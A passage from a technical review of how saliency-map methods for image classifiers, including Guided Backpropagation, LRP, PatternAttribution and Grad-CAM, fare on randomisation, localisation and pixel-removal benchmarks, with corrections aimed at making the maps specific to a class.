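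The second objection, from the previous section, is that neurons with large activations tend to contribute strongly whatever the weights above them, because a small activation needs an unusually large random weight to contribute more than a large one.

Binder and colleagues put a limit on how often that happens. Take $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, with every large one at least $K$ times any small one, and draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

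$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For one activation of 10 and one of 1, this probability is about 3%. With nine small activations for every large one, it rises to about 9%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of ResNet-50 and two other trained networks on 1,000 images, and found that they were small. So if the lower layers respond strongly to an animal's face and weakly to the grass, the face will probably dominate a random classifier's output as well, and a faithful map should still highlight it.

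The result covers only a single neuron and the size of a contribution, not its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the face may change from strong evidence for the class to strong evidence against it. The z-rule keeps that sign, whereas the z+-rule discards negative contributions. When a whole layer is random, nearly every strong feature still receives relevance under the z+-rule, through a positive weight into some neuron. Surviving activations can therefore explain why the same regions stay bright, but not why a map should otherwise stay the same.

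Shortcut connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in the last group of blocks. The 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their original values, because the shortcut carried most of the signal around the random layer. LRP can track the two routes separately. The relevance through the shortcut stayed practically the same, while the weaker part through the random weights changed a lot. The map as a whole barely changed, which is correct when the network's output has hardly changed. But this argument applies only to layers with a shortcut beside them. ResNet's last dense layer has none, so the argument can't justify a map that stays the same when that layer's weights are randomised.

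### How preprocessing changes the score

Ignoring signs can make two very different maps look the same, as the eight pixels showed. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the image's difference from a blank reference by the average gradient along the path between them, is a real example. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that it passes cascading randomisation when signs are kept, although it had failed when they were ignored. Keeping signs can also exaggerate a difference. Reversing the sign of a PatternAttribution map gives a correlation of −1 with the original, which looks like the greatest possible change, although the whole map has only been multiplied by −1.

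The scaling of the maps also affects SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. Suppose two maps are identical except that one has a single pixel ten times brighter than any other. Dividing by the maximum makes the rest of that map ten times fainter. If we ignore the two constants in the SSIM formula, the SSIM in every window without the bright pixel falls from 1 to about 0.04, although the patterns there are the same. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the average squared value, which one pixel in 50,000 hardly affects.

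Binder and colleagues cite Kokhlikyan and colleagues' finding that the same method can perform very differently when the network and the task change. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses the choice of task to repair the sanity check. In ordinary photographs with one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object. Yona and Greenfeld instead built images that contained both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The map for each trained network should then highlight only the object it was trained to name.

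Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Their maps marked the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. In a similar task with photographs, both methods marked only the espresso that the network had learned to recognise. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either method.

This result is compatible with the failures above. A network trained only to name digits can learn to ignore shapes in its early layers. Guided Backpropagation depends on those layers, but its map need not change between the digits 3 and 8 in the same network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* mentions that methods of this kind have helped to detect spurious correlations, and the same distinction may explain why. If a network relies on a watermark, its features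 respond to the watermark, and a map of those features can reveal it without being specific to a class.

Binder and colleagues suggest two repairs of their own. The first measures change only at pixels that the unrandomised layers respond to. The second removes the part of the map that passes through shortcuts before comparing maps. They admit that both are hard to define precisely and may need a different version for each type of network. Until these problems are solved, they would use the test only to check whether random weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

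Guided Backpropagation does badly even on that modest check when only the last layer is randomized. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still used it as the example of a method that fails sanity checks because it alters the backward pass.

### A random last layer acts like a made-up class

The two tests overlap at the first step of the cascade. A logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, so replacing its weights with random numbers creates the logit of a class that doesn't exist. Everything below, including the activations and the ReLU masks, stays the same. In the toy network, changing the top-layer weights of $A$ from 2 and −1 to −1 and 2 would turn $A$ into $B$. This helps explain why Sixt and colleagues found the same two groups of methods in both tests.

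Each later step is weaker evidence that a map depends on the class, because it also changes the features. If a map changes only once the convolutional layers are random, it depends on the features but not necessarily on the class. A method can even pass the whole cascade while ignoring the target class. For example, a method that always returned the gradient of $A + B$ would give the map (3, 3) for both classes in the toy network. It would fail the first test but pass the second, because random weights would change its map.

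Changing the class tests class sensitivity directly and needs only the trained network. It therefore avoids Binder and colleagues' objection that a partly randomized network is unlike any that people would use. Their point about noise still applies, because a method that produced new random noise for each map would pass both the class test and the weight test.

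## Which maps find the right object, and which find the pixels that matter to the score?

A map can respond to the class and still mark the wrong pixels, so researchers use two kinds of test to check the pixels. A localisation test checks whether the map highlights the object of the target class. A removal test covers the highest-ranked pixels, runs the altered image through the network again and measures how far the class score falls.

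A faithful map can pass a test that covers pixels and fail one that measures localisation, because the evidence for a class isn't always the object itself. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* mentions classifiers that find a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. A map that marks the grass does poorly on localisation, even though covering the grass lowers the class score.

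### Photographs of one object

Gu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using AlexNet and VGG-16. They compared the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, LRP with the z+-rule, and two contrastive versions of LRP, which subtract a second map that stands for the opposite of the class. They did not test PatternAttribution.

Always pointing at the centre of the image does well on these photographs, so the researchers made the pointing game harder. They kept only the brightest pixels, enough to make up a chosen share of the map's total, and counted a hit if those pixels lay inside the object's bounding box. They published the results only as curves. Both contrastive versions were consistently more accurate than ordinary LRP, but on VGG-16 Guided Backpropagation did best when only the very brightest pixels were kept.

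For the removal test, they found the brightest point of each map, replaced the 9×9 pixels around it with the dataset's average for those positions, and recorded the fall in the score of the correct class. The average falls were:

| Network | Random patch | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | LRP, z+-rule | Contrastive LRP, version 1 | Contrastive LRP, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
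| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

Guided Backpropagation clearly does best on VGG-16, where its map hardly changes with the class. LRP does slightly worse than the plain gradient on both networks. The contrastive versions improve on LRP by more than 0.04 on AlexNet but by 0.02 at most on VGG-16. The patch covers only 0.16% of a 224×224 image, so these numbers measure the single brightest spot and little else in the map.

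Gu and colleagues treated the fall in the score as a measure of how class-discriminative a map is. But they recorded the score of only one class, usually for a photograph with one main object, so a method that marks that object regardless of the target class can still produce the largest fall.

The toy network from the earlier sections shows how a method can get a perfect score this way. For the image (2, 1), the logits are $A = 6$ and $B = 3$. Suppose a method returns the image itself as its map, so it marks the first pixel for both classes. Setting that pixel to zero lowers $A$ from 6 to 0, the largest drop possible, but leaves $B$ at 3. The map for $B$ is therefore useless, and a test that uses only the highest-scoring class would miss this. To catch the error, we would need to make a map for each class and check that removing its brightest pixels lowers that class's logit more than the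 other's.

### All three methods on VGG-16

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) compared Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP on VGG-16 in *Restricting the Flow*. The paper introduced their own method, which adds noise inside the network to find which regions it doesn't need.

Their localisation test used 11,849 ImageNet images in which the object's bounding box covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the map's $n$ highest-valued pixels that fall inside the box. A random map scores 0.167, so the average box covers about a sixth of the image.

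Their removal test divides the image into square tiles and ranks them by the sum of the map's values in each tile. It replaces the tiles with a constant colour one by one, starting with the highest-ranked in the first run and the lowest-ranked in the second, and records the class probability after each step. It then rescales the probability so that 1 is the network's average on intact images and 0 is its average on fully covered ones. The score is the area between the two probability curves, which is zero for a random ranking. A good map gives a large area because the probability falls early in the first run and stays high until late in the second.

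| Method on VGG-16 | Bounding box | Removal, 8×8 tiles | Removal, 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient, signs kept | 0.276 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient, signs ignored | 0.393 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.373 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.457 |
| LRP, z+-rule | 0.397 | 0.471 | 0.486 |
| LRP, α = 0 variant | 0.441 | 0.462 | 0.467 |
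| Grad-CAM | 0.399 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Their own method | 0.593 | 0.582 | 0.585 |

The three methods perform similarly, and their order depends on the test. Guided Backpropagation ranks first of the three with 14×14 tiles but last on bounding boxes, where it does worse than the absolute value of the gradient. With 8×8 tiles, the z+-rule does better than Guided Backpropagation. PatternAttribution ranks last in both removal tests, although it came first in Kindermans and colleagues' patch-removal test.

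The two gradient rows come from the same derivatives. Within a tile, positive and negative values largely cancel when summed, so keeping the signs reduces the removal score to almost nothing. How we combine channels and signs into one number can therefore matter more than the choice between Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

Schulz and colleagues describe the α = 0 variant as using β = −1 and ε = 5, although their results table lists β as 1. With α = 0 and β = −1, the αβ-rule passes all of a neuron's relevance to the inputs that *lower* its value. It is hard to see why that should explain a prediction, yet this variant has the best bounding-box score of any form of LRP in the comparison. Schulz and colleagues chose it because it did better on the bounding-box task, which gives it an advantage there. Its shares are also non-negative, as under the z+-rule, so we'd expect information about the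 class to fade in the same way.

Their own method had a similar advantage in the removal test, because they used that test to choose its settings. Its lead on bounding boxes is harder to attribute to such an advantage.

Of the three methods, only Guided Backpropagation was tested on ResNet-50, because the code used for PatternAttribution and LRP couldn't handle shortcut connections. It scored 0.388 on bounding boxes and 0.515 with 14×14 tiles, compared with 0.465 and 0.541 for Grad-CAM.

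Each image has one labelled class, so a map that ignores the class can also do well here. In the same paper, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP stayed similar after Schulz and colleagues randomised much of the network.

### What removal does to an image

A photograph with grey tiles is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost evidence, or because networks are sensitive to small changes and replacing a tile disrupted the output, even if the tile contained nothing meaningful. Schulz and colleagues give this as their reason for removing tiles in both orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first. Starting with the lowest-ranked tiles rewards a map that finds the regions sufficient for the classification.

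Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more thorough remedy, called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It works like this:

1. Make a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed fraction of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. Hooker and colleagues repeated this five times for each method and each fraction.
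4. Compare the new network's accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. A good map should cause a bigger loss.

The retrained network was trained on damaged images, so the damage itself should no longer cause errors. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative and removed those last. The retrained network's accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

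With ResNet-50 on photographs, Guided Backpropagation, the gradient and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. With Guided Backpropagation's ranking, accuracy didn't drop until they had removed 70% of the pixels. Neither study included LRP or PatternAttribution.

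This result contrasts sharply with Guided Backpropagation's win in Gu and colleagues' test, but the two tests measure different things. Gu and colleagues measured what one trained network loses, while ROAR measures how much a new network can still learn from what is left. Suppose a zebra's head and its flank are each enough to identify it, and the original network relies on the head. A map that marks the head is correct, but a new network trained on headless zebras would use the flank and lose almost no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

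The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* points out that a blanked patch can still influence a network through its shape and location. Guided Backpropagation mostly marks edges, so removing its top pixels may leave a grey outline of the object, which a new network could learn to recognise. Random removal leaves no such outline. This might explain part of the result, though neither ROAR study isolates the effect.

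*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues that a map with less information about the network's decision can score better on ROAR, and that the test tends to favour blurry maps, which would put Guided Backpropagation's sharp maps at a disadvantage. I therefore take Guided Backpropagation's ROAR results as evidence that it misses some of the information about a label, but not that it marks irrelevant pixels.

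### Questions about generated scenes

Another way to avoid damaged images is to use pictures whose relevant object is known in advance. CLEVR-XAI consists of 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, and it records which objects each question concerns.

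Leila Arras and her colleagues trained a Relation Network, a 12-layer network that combines image features with an encoding of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest pixels as the object contains and gives the share that lies on it, like Schulz and colleagues' bounding-box test but with the object's exact outline. For the simple questions that the network answered correctly, the average scores were:

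| Method | Mass on target object | Rank accuracy | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+-rule with the bounded-input rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z+-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

PatternAttribution wasn't among the ten methods they compared.

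The last column shows where the misplaced part of each map falls. Guided Backpropagation puts 0.14 of its total on the wrong objects and 0.28 on the grey background, which contains no information. LRP puts 0.11 on the wrong objects and 0.04 on the background. Guided Backpropagation's lead over the gradient depends on the size of the object. When the target covers more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rises to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP, which is still the highest.

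The choice of LRP rule had a large effect. Using the ε-rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower scores, using it in all the dense layers lowered them consistently, and using it in every layer did very badly. Applying Guided Backpropagation's backward ReLU throughout the network, instead of only in the convolutional layers, raised its score by about 0.10.

Arras and her colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself, including the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. Their numbers are therefore upper limits on what a user can expect with an ordinary photograph, where there is no known answer to tune against.

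The CLEVR-XAI paper presents its results as contradicting both ROAR and the randomisation tests, since Guided Backpropagation failed those and did well on CLEVR-XAI. But when Sixt and Landgraf swapped the right answer for a wrong one, LRP's map still marked the same object. CLEVR-XAI therefore can't detect when a map doesn't depend on the class, although it can detect when one doesn't depend on the question.

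Arras and her colleagues also question whether ImageNet maps should differ between classes at all. They find it unsurprising that the maps look alike, because a classifier trained on single objects processes the whole picture in the same way for every class and separates the classes only in its last layer. This describes the features fairly, but the last layer can still weight the zebra's features positively for one class and negatively for another, and a map for a single logit should reflect that.

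### Four photographs in a grid

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele combined ImageNet photographs into two-by-two grids, so that each image contained several classes. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They had introduced most of these tests a year earlier in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), and added LRP in the later version. They tested VGG19 and ResNet-152, which are deeper relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, along with five other networks. They covered Guided Backpropagation and several composite forms of LRP, but not PatternAttribution.

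Their simplest test, the grid pointing game, uses four photographs of different classes. The network processes the whole grid and gives one score per class. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the map at pixel $p$, the localisation score for the class shown in cell $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1. If a method gives the same map for all four classes, its four scores add up to 1, so their average is exactly 0.25. That is the same as the average for a uniform grey square, however well the map outlines the four objects. The grid pointing game therefore tests class specificity.

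Guided Backpropagation did poorly when traced back to the pixels. Its positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. LRP did well at every depth, using the ε-rule in the dense layers, the z+-rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele give the scores only as plots.

ResNet-152's architecture may help explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. The network's last convolutional layer feeds an average over all positions, so every position receives the same backward signal, which contains no information about where the class is. The method's score is therefore constant at that layer, and any preference for one cell has to come from the ReLU masks in earlier layers.

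A low score doesn't always mean that a method ignores the class. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (which is equivalent to the z-rule) also scored poorly at the pixel level. But when Rao, Böhle and Schiele blurred the maps from gradient times input, the scores on VGG19 improved greatly. In one picture of a dog and a wolf, the original map covered both animals, but after blurring only the dog had positive values, so the original map did contain class information, hidden by speckle. The same blurring didn't help on ResNet-152 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions.

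They also varied γ in the convolutional layers, with the ε-rule above them. Localisation was poor for values up to 0.01 and good for 0.1, 0.25 and the z+-rule, which is the limit of large γ. In the toy network, a larger γ made the two classes' maps more alike, but that network used γ in every layer. Here the ε-rule first determines which cells count for the class and which count against it, and the lower layers mostly preserve those signs. The test also counts only positive values, so cells with negative relevance are left out.

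This explains LRP's success, but Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out that the last layers largely determine the map's location and that the map leaves out negative contributions from the layers below. They didn't test LRP with the z+-rule in every layer, which produced maps that weren't specific to a class in Gu and colleagues' experiments, so their result supports only composite LRP.

The grid pointing game is also flawed because every photograph can influence every class score. Two dog breeds share features, so a map for one breed may rightly mark the other. A stricter version, DiFull, removes this influence by giving each photograph its own classification head. A less strict version, DiPart, lets a head receive some signal from across the border between cells.

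On DiFull, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and the gradient were all nearly perfect. Grad-CAM failed when the same class appeared in two cells, because it marked both. But Guided Backpropagation's near-perfect score is not evidence that its map depends on the class. The backward signal can't leave the chosen cell, so even a method that gave the same map for zebra and elephant would stay inside it. DiFull only tests whether a map marks pixels that can't affect the score.

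LRP can be made to fail even this test. Rao, Böhle and Schiele added a layer with two extra neurons that collect the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative. The two cancel, so the network's output stays the same for every image. Suppose the real evidence contributes 1 to a neuron and the extra pair contributes 100 and −100. The z+-rule ignores the −100 and sends 100/101 of the relevance, about 99%, to photographs that have no effect on the score. The z-rule would send 100 and −100 to the same pixels, where they cancel. The network is contrived, but it shows that z+-rule maps can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

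### A pointing game from 2026

*Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the pointing game on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines, and includes a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It also finds a fault in the usual scoring. Quantus, a popular software library for such tests, counts a hit if *any* pixel with the map's maximum value lies on the object. Some methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, give one value to a whole region, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum, and a region that only touches the object counts as a hit. Choosing one of those pixels at random removes most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP.

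The paper then averages every map over cells of 16×16 pixels to compare the methods fairly. On ViT-B/16, LRP with the γ-rule and AttnLRP, the version for transformers, lead. On ResNet-50, LRP with the γ-rule shares the lead with Grad-CAM and the related method LayerCAM. On VGG-16, the best of the established methods is Grad-CAM++, which is also related to Grad-CAM. LRP therefore localises well on newer networks too.

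### The tests side by side

The last column marks whether a map that ignores the target class would be likely to get a bad score.

| Test | Network | Methods covered here | Ranking, best first | Detects a map that ignores the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Gu and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG-16 | Guided Backpropagation, LRP (z+-rule), contrastive LRP | Contrastive LRP above LRP; Guided Backpropagation first on VGG-16 for the brightest pixels | No |
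| 9×9 patch removal, Gu and colleagues | AlexNet | Same | Contrastive LRP, Guided Backpropagation, LRP | No |
| 9×9 patch removal, Gu and colleagues | VGG-16 | Same | Guided Backpropagation, contrastive LRP, LRP | No |
| Bounding boxes, Schulz and colleagues | VGG-16 | All three, with two LRP rules | LRP (α = 0), PatternAttribution, LRP (z+-rule), Guided Backpropagation | No |
| Removal of 14×14 tiles, Schulz and colleagues | VGG-16 | Same | Guided Backpropagation, LRP (z+-rule), LRP (α = 0), PatternAttribution | No |
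| ROAR, Hooker and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Guided Backpropagation | Below random | No |
| CLEVR-XAI | Relation Network | Guided Backpropagation, LRP (several rules) | LRP (z+-rule), Guided Backpropagation | No, only one that ignores the question |
| Grid pointing game, Rao, Böhle and Schiele | VGG19, ResNet-152 | Guided Backpropagation, composite LRP | Composite LRP far ahead | Yes |
| DiFull, Rao, Böhle and Schiele | VGG19, ResNet-152 | Same | All nearly perfect | No |
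| Pointing game, *Playing the network backward* | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | LRP (γ-rule), and AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 | Among the leaders on both | No |

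## Can the maps be made specific to a class?

Maps for different classes that look identical usually still differ slightly, and most corrections compare the maps for several classes to make that difference clearer. Composite LRP instead changes the backward pass so that less class information is lost. Guided Grad-CAM takes its class information from a second method, Grad-CAM.

### Subtracting a map for the opposite class

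Zhang, Lin and colleagues published an early version of this idea in 2016, called contrastive excitation backpropagation. Excitation backpropagation follows only positive contributions, like LRP's z+-rule. The contrastive version makes a second map for "not zebra" by reversing the signs of the weights that feed the zebra logit, then subtracts that map from the one for "zebra".

Other backpropagation methods can use the same subtraction, but their two maps may have different totals and so need normalising first. Gu and colleagues object that normalising makes the result depend on each map's largest value, which could come from a single noisy pixel. If one pixel in the "not zebra" map is ten times brighter than the rest, dividing the map by that pixel's value leaves the others at 0.1 or below, so the subtraction removes very little from the zebra map.

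LRP doesn't need this step, because its maps add up to the score that started the backward pass. In contrastive LRP, Gu and colleagues start both passes with the target's score and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

There are two ways to construct the opposite class. Version 1 spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes (999 on ImageNet). Version 2 keeps the target's own neuron but reverses the signs of its last-layer weights.

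Both versions work on the toy network. For the image (1, 1), the z+-rule gives the map (2, 1) for $A$. In version 1, the only other class is $B$, whose map is (1, 2). In version 2, the weights of $A$ change from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1, so $h_2$ becomes the only positive contributor and the map is again (1, 2). Subtracting (1, 2) from (2, 1) gives (1, −1), and clipping at zero leaves (1, 0). The corrected map correctly highlights only the first pixel for $A$, but gives it a value of 1 although it contributed 3 to the logit.

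Subtraction leaves less of the score with each additional mixing layer. In the two-neuron chain used earlier to explain convergence, 1/3 of the score remains after one layer, 1/9 after two, and 1/27 after three. The right pixel still has the larger value, but after about sixteen layers the remainder would be smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Complete convergence would leave a blank map after subtraction, so the method works only if convergence is incomplete.

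On VGG-16, both contrastive versions marked only the zebras when the target class was "zebra", even in a photograph of a zebra herd and an elephant herd. Gu and colleagues admit that the corrected maps don't always make sense to a person, partly because VGG-16 wasn't trained to give several labels to one picture. They also left GoogLeNet out of their measurements because the zeros its convolutions add around the edges strongly affected its output and spoiled the maps.

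Their most convincing test concerns neurons inside the network. They took a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop and made maps for eight active neurons in the first dense layer. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps. Version 2 gave mostly different ones, with one neuron's map marking a toy lion, another's a gorilla and another's a panda. For each map, they then covered the 9×9 patch of the photograph where the map was brightest and recorded the change in all eight neurons' activations. The neuron whose map was used to pick the patch often lost the most activation. This tests whether a map marks what matters more to its own neuron than to the others, which a removal test on one class can't do. But the published results cover only eight neurons in one picture, and two of those neurons had the same map.

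Even when subtraction works perfectly, it can remove evidence for the class. For example, a pair of legs that raises both the "zebra" and "horse" logits is evidence for "zebra", but subtracting the horse map removes the legs from the zebra map. The corrected map shows what favors "zebra" over other classes rather than everything that raised the zebra logit. Gu and colleagues found the opposite problem with closely related classes, whose corrected maps still looked alike.

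### Choosing how much to subtract from each class

Version 1 of contrastive LRP subtracts equally for every other class, whether or not it appears in the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that this can cancel relevance that belongs to the target and leave a less important pixel as the brightest. They start the backward pass from the gradient of the target's probability instead. If $\hat y_t$ is the probability of the target class and $\hat y_n$ that of another class, the starting relevances are

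$$R_t = \hat y_t(1-\hat y_t), \qquad R_n = -\,\hat y_t\,\hat y_n$$

Suppose the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.1. The pass for "zebra" then starts with +0.24 at "zebra", −0.18 at "elephant" and −0.06 spread over the other classes. "Elephant" receives 75% of the total penalty, whereas under version 1 it would receive about 0.1%, the same as every other non-target class. In a two-class network the methods give the same map, since there is only one class to subtract.

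Iwana and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet images. They covered each image at its map's brightest point with patches of 1×1 to 9×9 pixels and measured how much the target class's probability fell. When the target was the labelled class, their method beat both LRP and contrastive LRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than their method with patches of 5×5 or more.

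They then realised that a method might do well on this test just by finding the most conspicuous object, so they repeated the test for the class with the second-highest probability. Their method now did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell below contrastive LRP. With ordinary LRP, covering the brightest point made the second class *more* probable, apparently because the point lay on the main object and covering it weakened the competing class.

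This is good evidence against ordinary LRP, but the test somewhat favours softmax-gradient LRP, the only one of the methods that starts from a probability. A class's probability rises when competing scores fall. Recording the second class's logit would show whether the patch contained evidence for that class or only lacked evidence for its rival.

The method fails when the target fills the whole picture or only a small part of it. In a photograph where the target was "chocolate sauce", the other classes overwhelmed it. Contrastive LRP failed on the same pictures. The maps from ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 resembled those from VGG-16, but on Inception v3 all the LRP methods marked only a few scattered pixels.

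### Keeping negative relevance near the logits

Composite LRP doesn't need a second map, because its rules for the dense layers keep the evidence against the class. Researchers had adopted it because its maps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured whether the maps were actually better in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

In one example, VGG-16 scored a photograph of a cat and a dog, and each method produced one map for "tiger cat" and one for "Bernese mountain dog". Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, the z+-rule and the z-rule marked much the same areas in both maps. The composite maps marked the target animal in red, as evidence for the class, and could mark the other animal in blue, as evidence against it.

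For the measurements, they computed the share $\mu$ of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the target's bounding box, and a weighted version that corrects for the size of the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu\,\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. An evenly grey map has a $\mu_w$ of 1, and a $\mu_w$ of 2 means that the box contains twice as much relevance as it would if relevance were spread evenly over the image.

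They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, where one picture can contain several classes. They ran VGG-16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which have one label each. To justify using boxes, they first covered either the object or its surroundings. Covering the object lowered the class's logit more, so the networks relied mainly on the object.

| Method | VOC, $\mu$ | VOC, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ |
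|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite LRP, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| z-rule throughout | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| z+-rule throughout | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | not tested | 0.698 | 1.591 |
| Evenly grey map | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

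In the two rows that use α = 1, replacing the z+-rule throughout with composite LRP raises $\mu$ on VOC from 0.403 to 0.539. On ImageNet, it lowers $\mu$ slightly, from 0.699 to 0.690, and improves only the weighted score. We'd expect this from a correction that makes the map specific to a class again, because marking every object doesn't lower the score when the picture contains only one. But the two datasets also used different networks, so the number of classes per picture may not be the whole explanation.

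For another figure, they kept the composite rules in the dense layers but used the flat rule, which assigns equal shares, in every convolutional and pooling layer. The map became a coarse blob but still depended on the target. The class information therefore enters in the dense layers, which select the part of the image that counts for the class.

Sixt and colleagues found that the repair is limited because, on VGG-16, the dense layers only rescale regions of the map, while the fine detail within each region still converges. If a zebra stands on the left and an elephant on the right, the z+-rule produces the same stripes and the same trunk in the maps for both classes, with different strengths and signs. The maps can therefore distinguish two animals in different places, but they can't show which details of one cat's face favour "Persian cat" over "Siamese cat".

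On ResNet-50, the convergence remains even with composite rules, because the network has only one dense layer and the αβ-rule still applies to nearly the whole backward pass. Yet composite LRP did well on the four-photograph grids in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, including on ResNet-152. These results are compatible because the grids test only whether relevance falls in the correct quarter of the picture.

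LRP's developers accepted the basic fault early on. Binder and Samek, who helped to invent LRP, co-authored Kohlbrenner's paper, which acknowledges that using the αβ-rule throughout a network tends to mark similar features whichever class one asks about. More recently, Samek also co-authored *Playing the network backward*, which derives the gradient and all the αβ-rules from a two-player game on the network's graph. Each rule corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, which gives researchers a common way to compare the rules but does not defend them against the convergence theorem.

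### Multiplying by a coarse class map

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced together with Grad-CAM, leaves Guided Backpropagation as it is and multiplies its map by another one, pixel by pixel:

$$H_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = H_{\text{Guided Backpropagation}} \odot H_{\text{Grad-CAM}}$$

Grad-CAM provides nearly all of the class information. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the target class's logit, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Those gradients make the result depend on the target class. Guided Backpropagation provides the edges, which are almost the same for every class.

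Suppose Guided Backpropagation assigns 100 to the edges of both the zebra and the elephant. If Grad-CAM's map for "zebra" is 0.9 on the zebra and 0.1 on the elephant, multiplying the two maps gives 90 on the zebra and 10 on the elephant. If Grad-CAM's values are swapped for "elephant", the results are swapped too. As with composite LRP, the fine details don't depend on the class, and a coarse class-dependent factor only changes their brightness. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map has 7×7 cells, so each cell covers about 32×32 pixels of a standard 224×224 image. Differences between classes within one cell are mostly lost.

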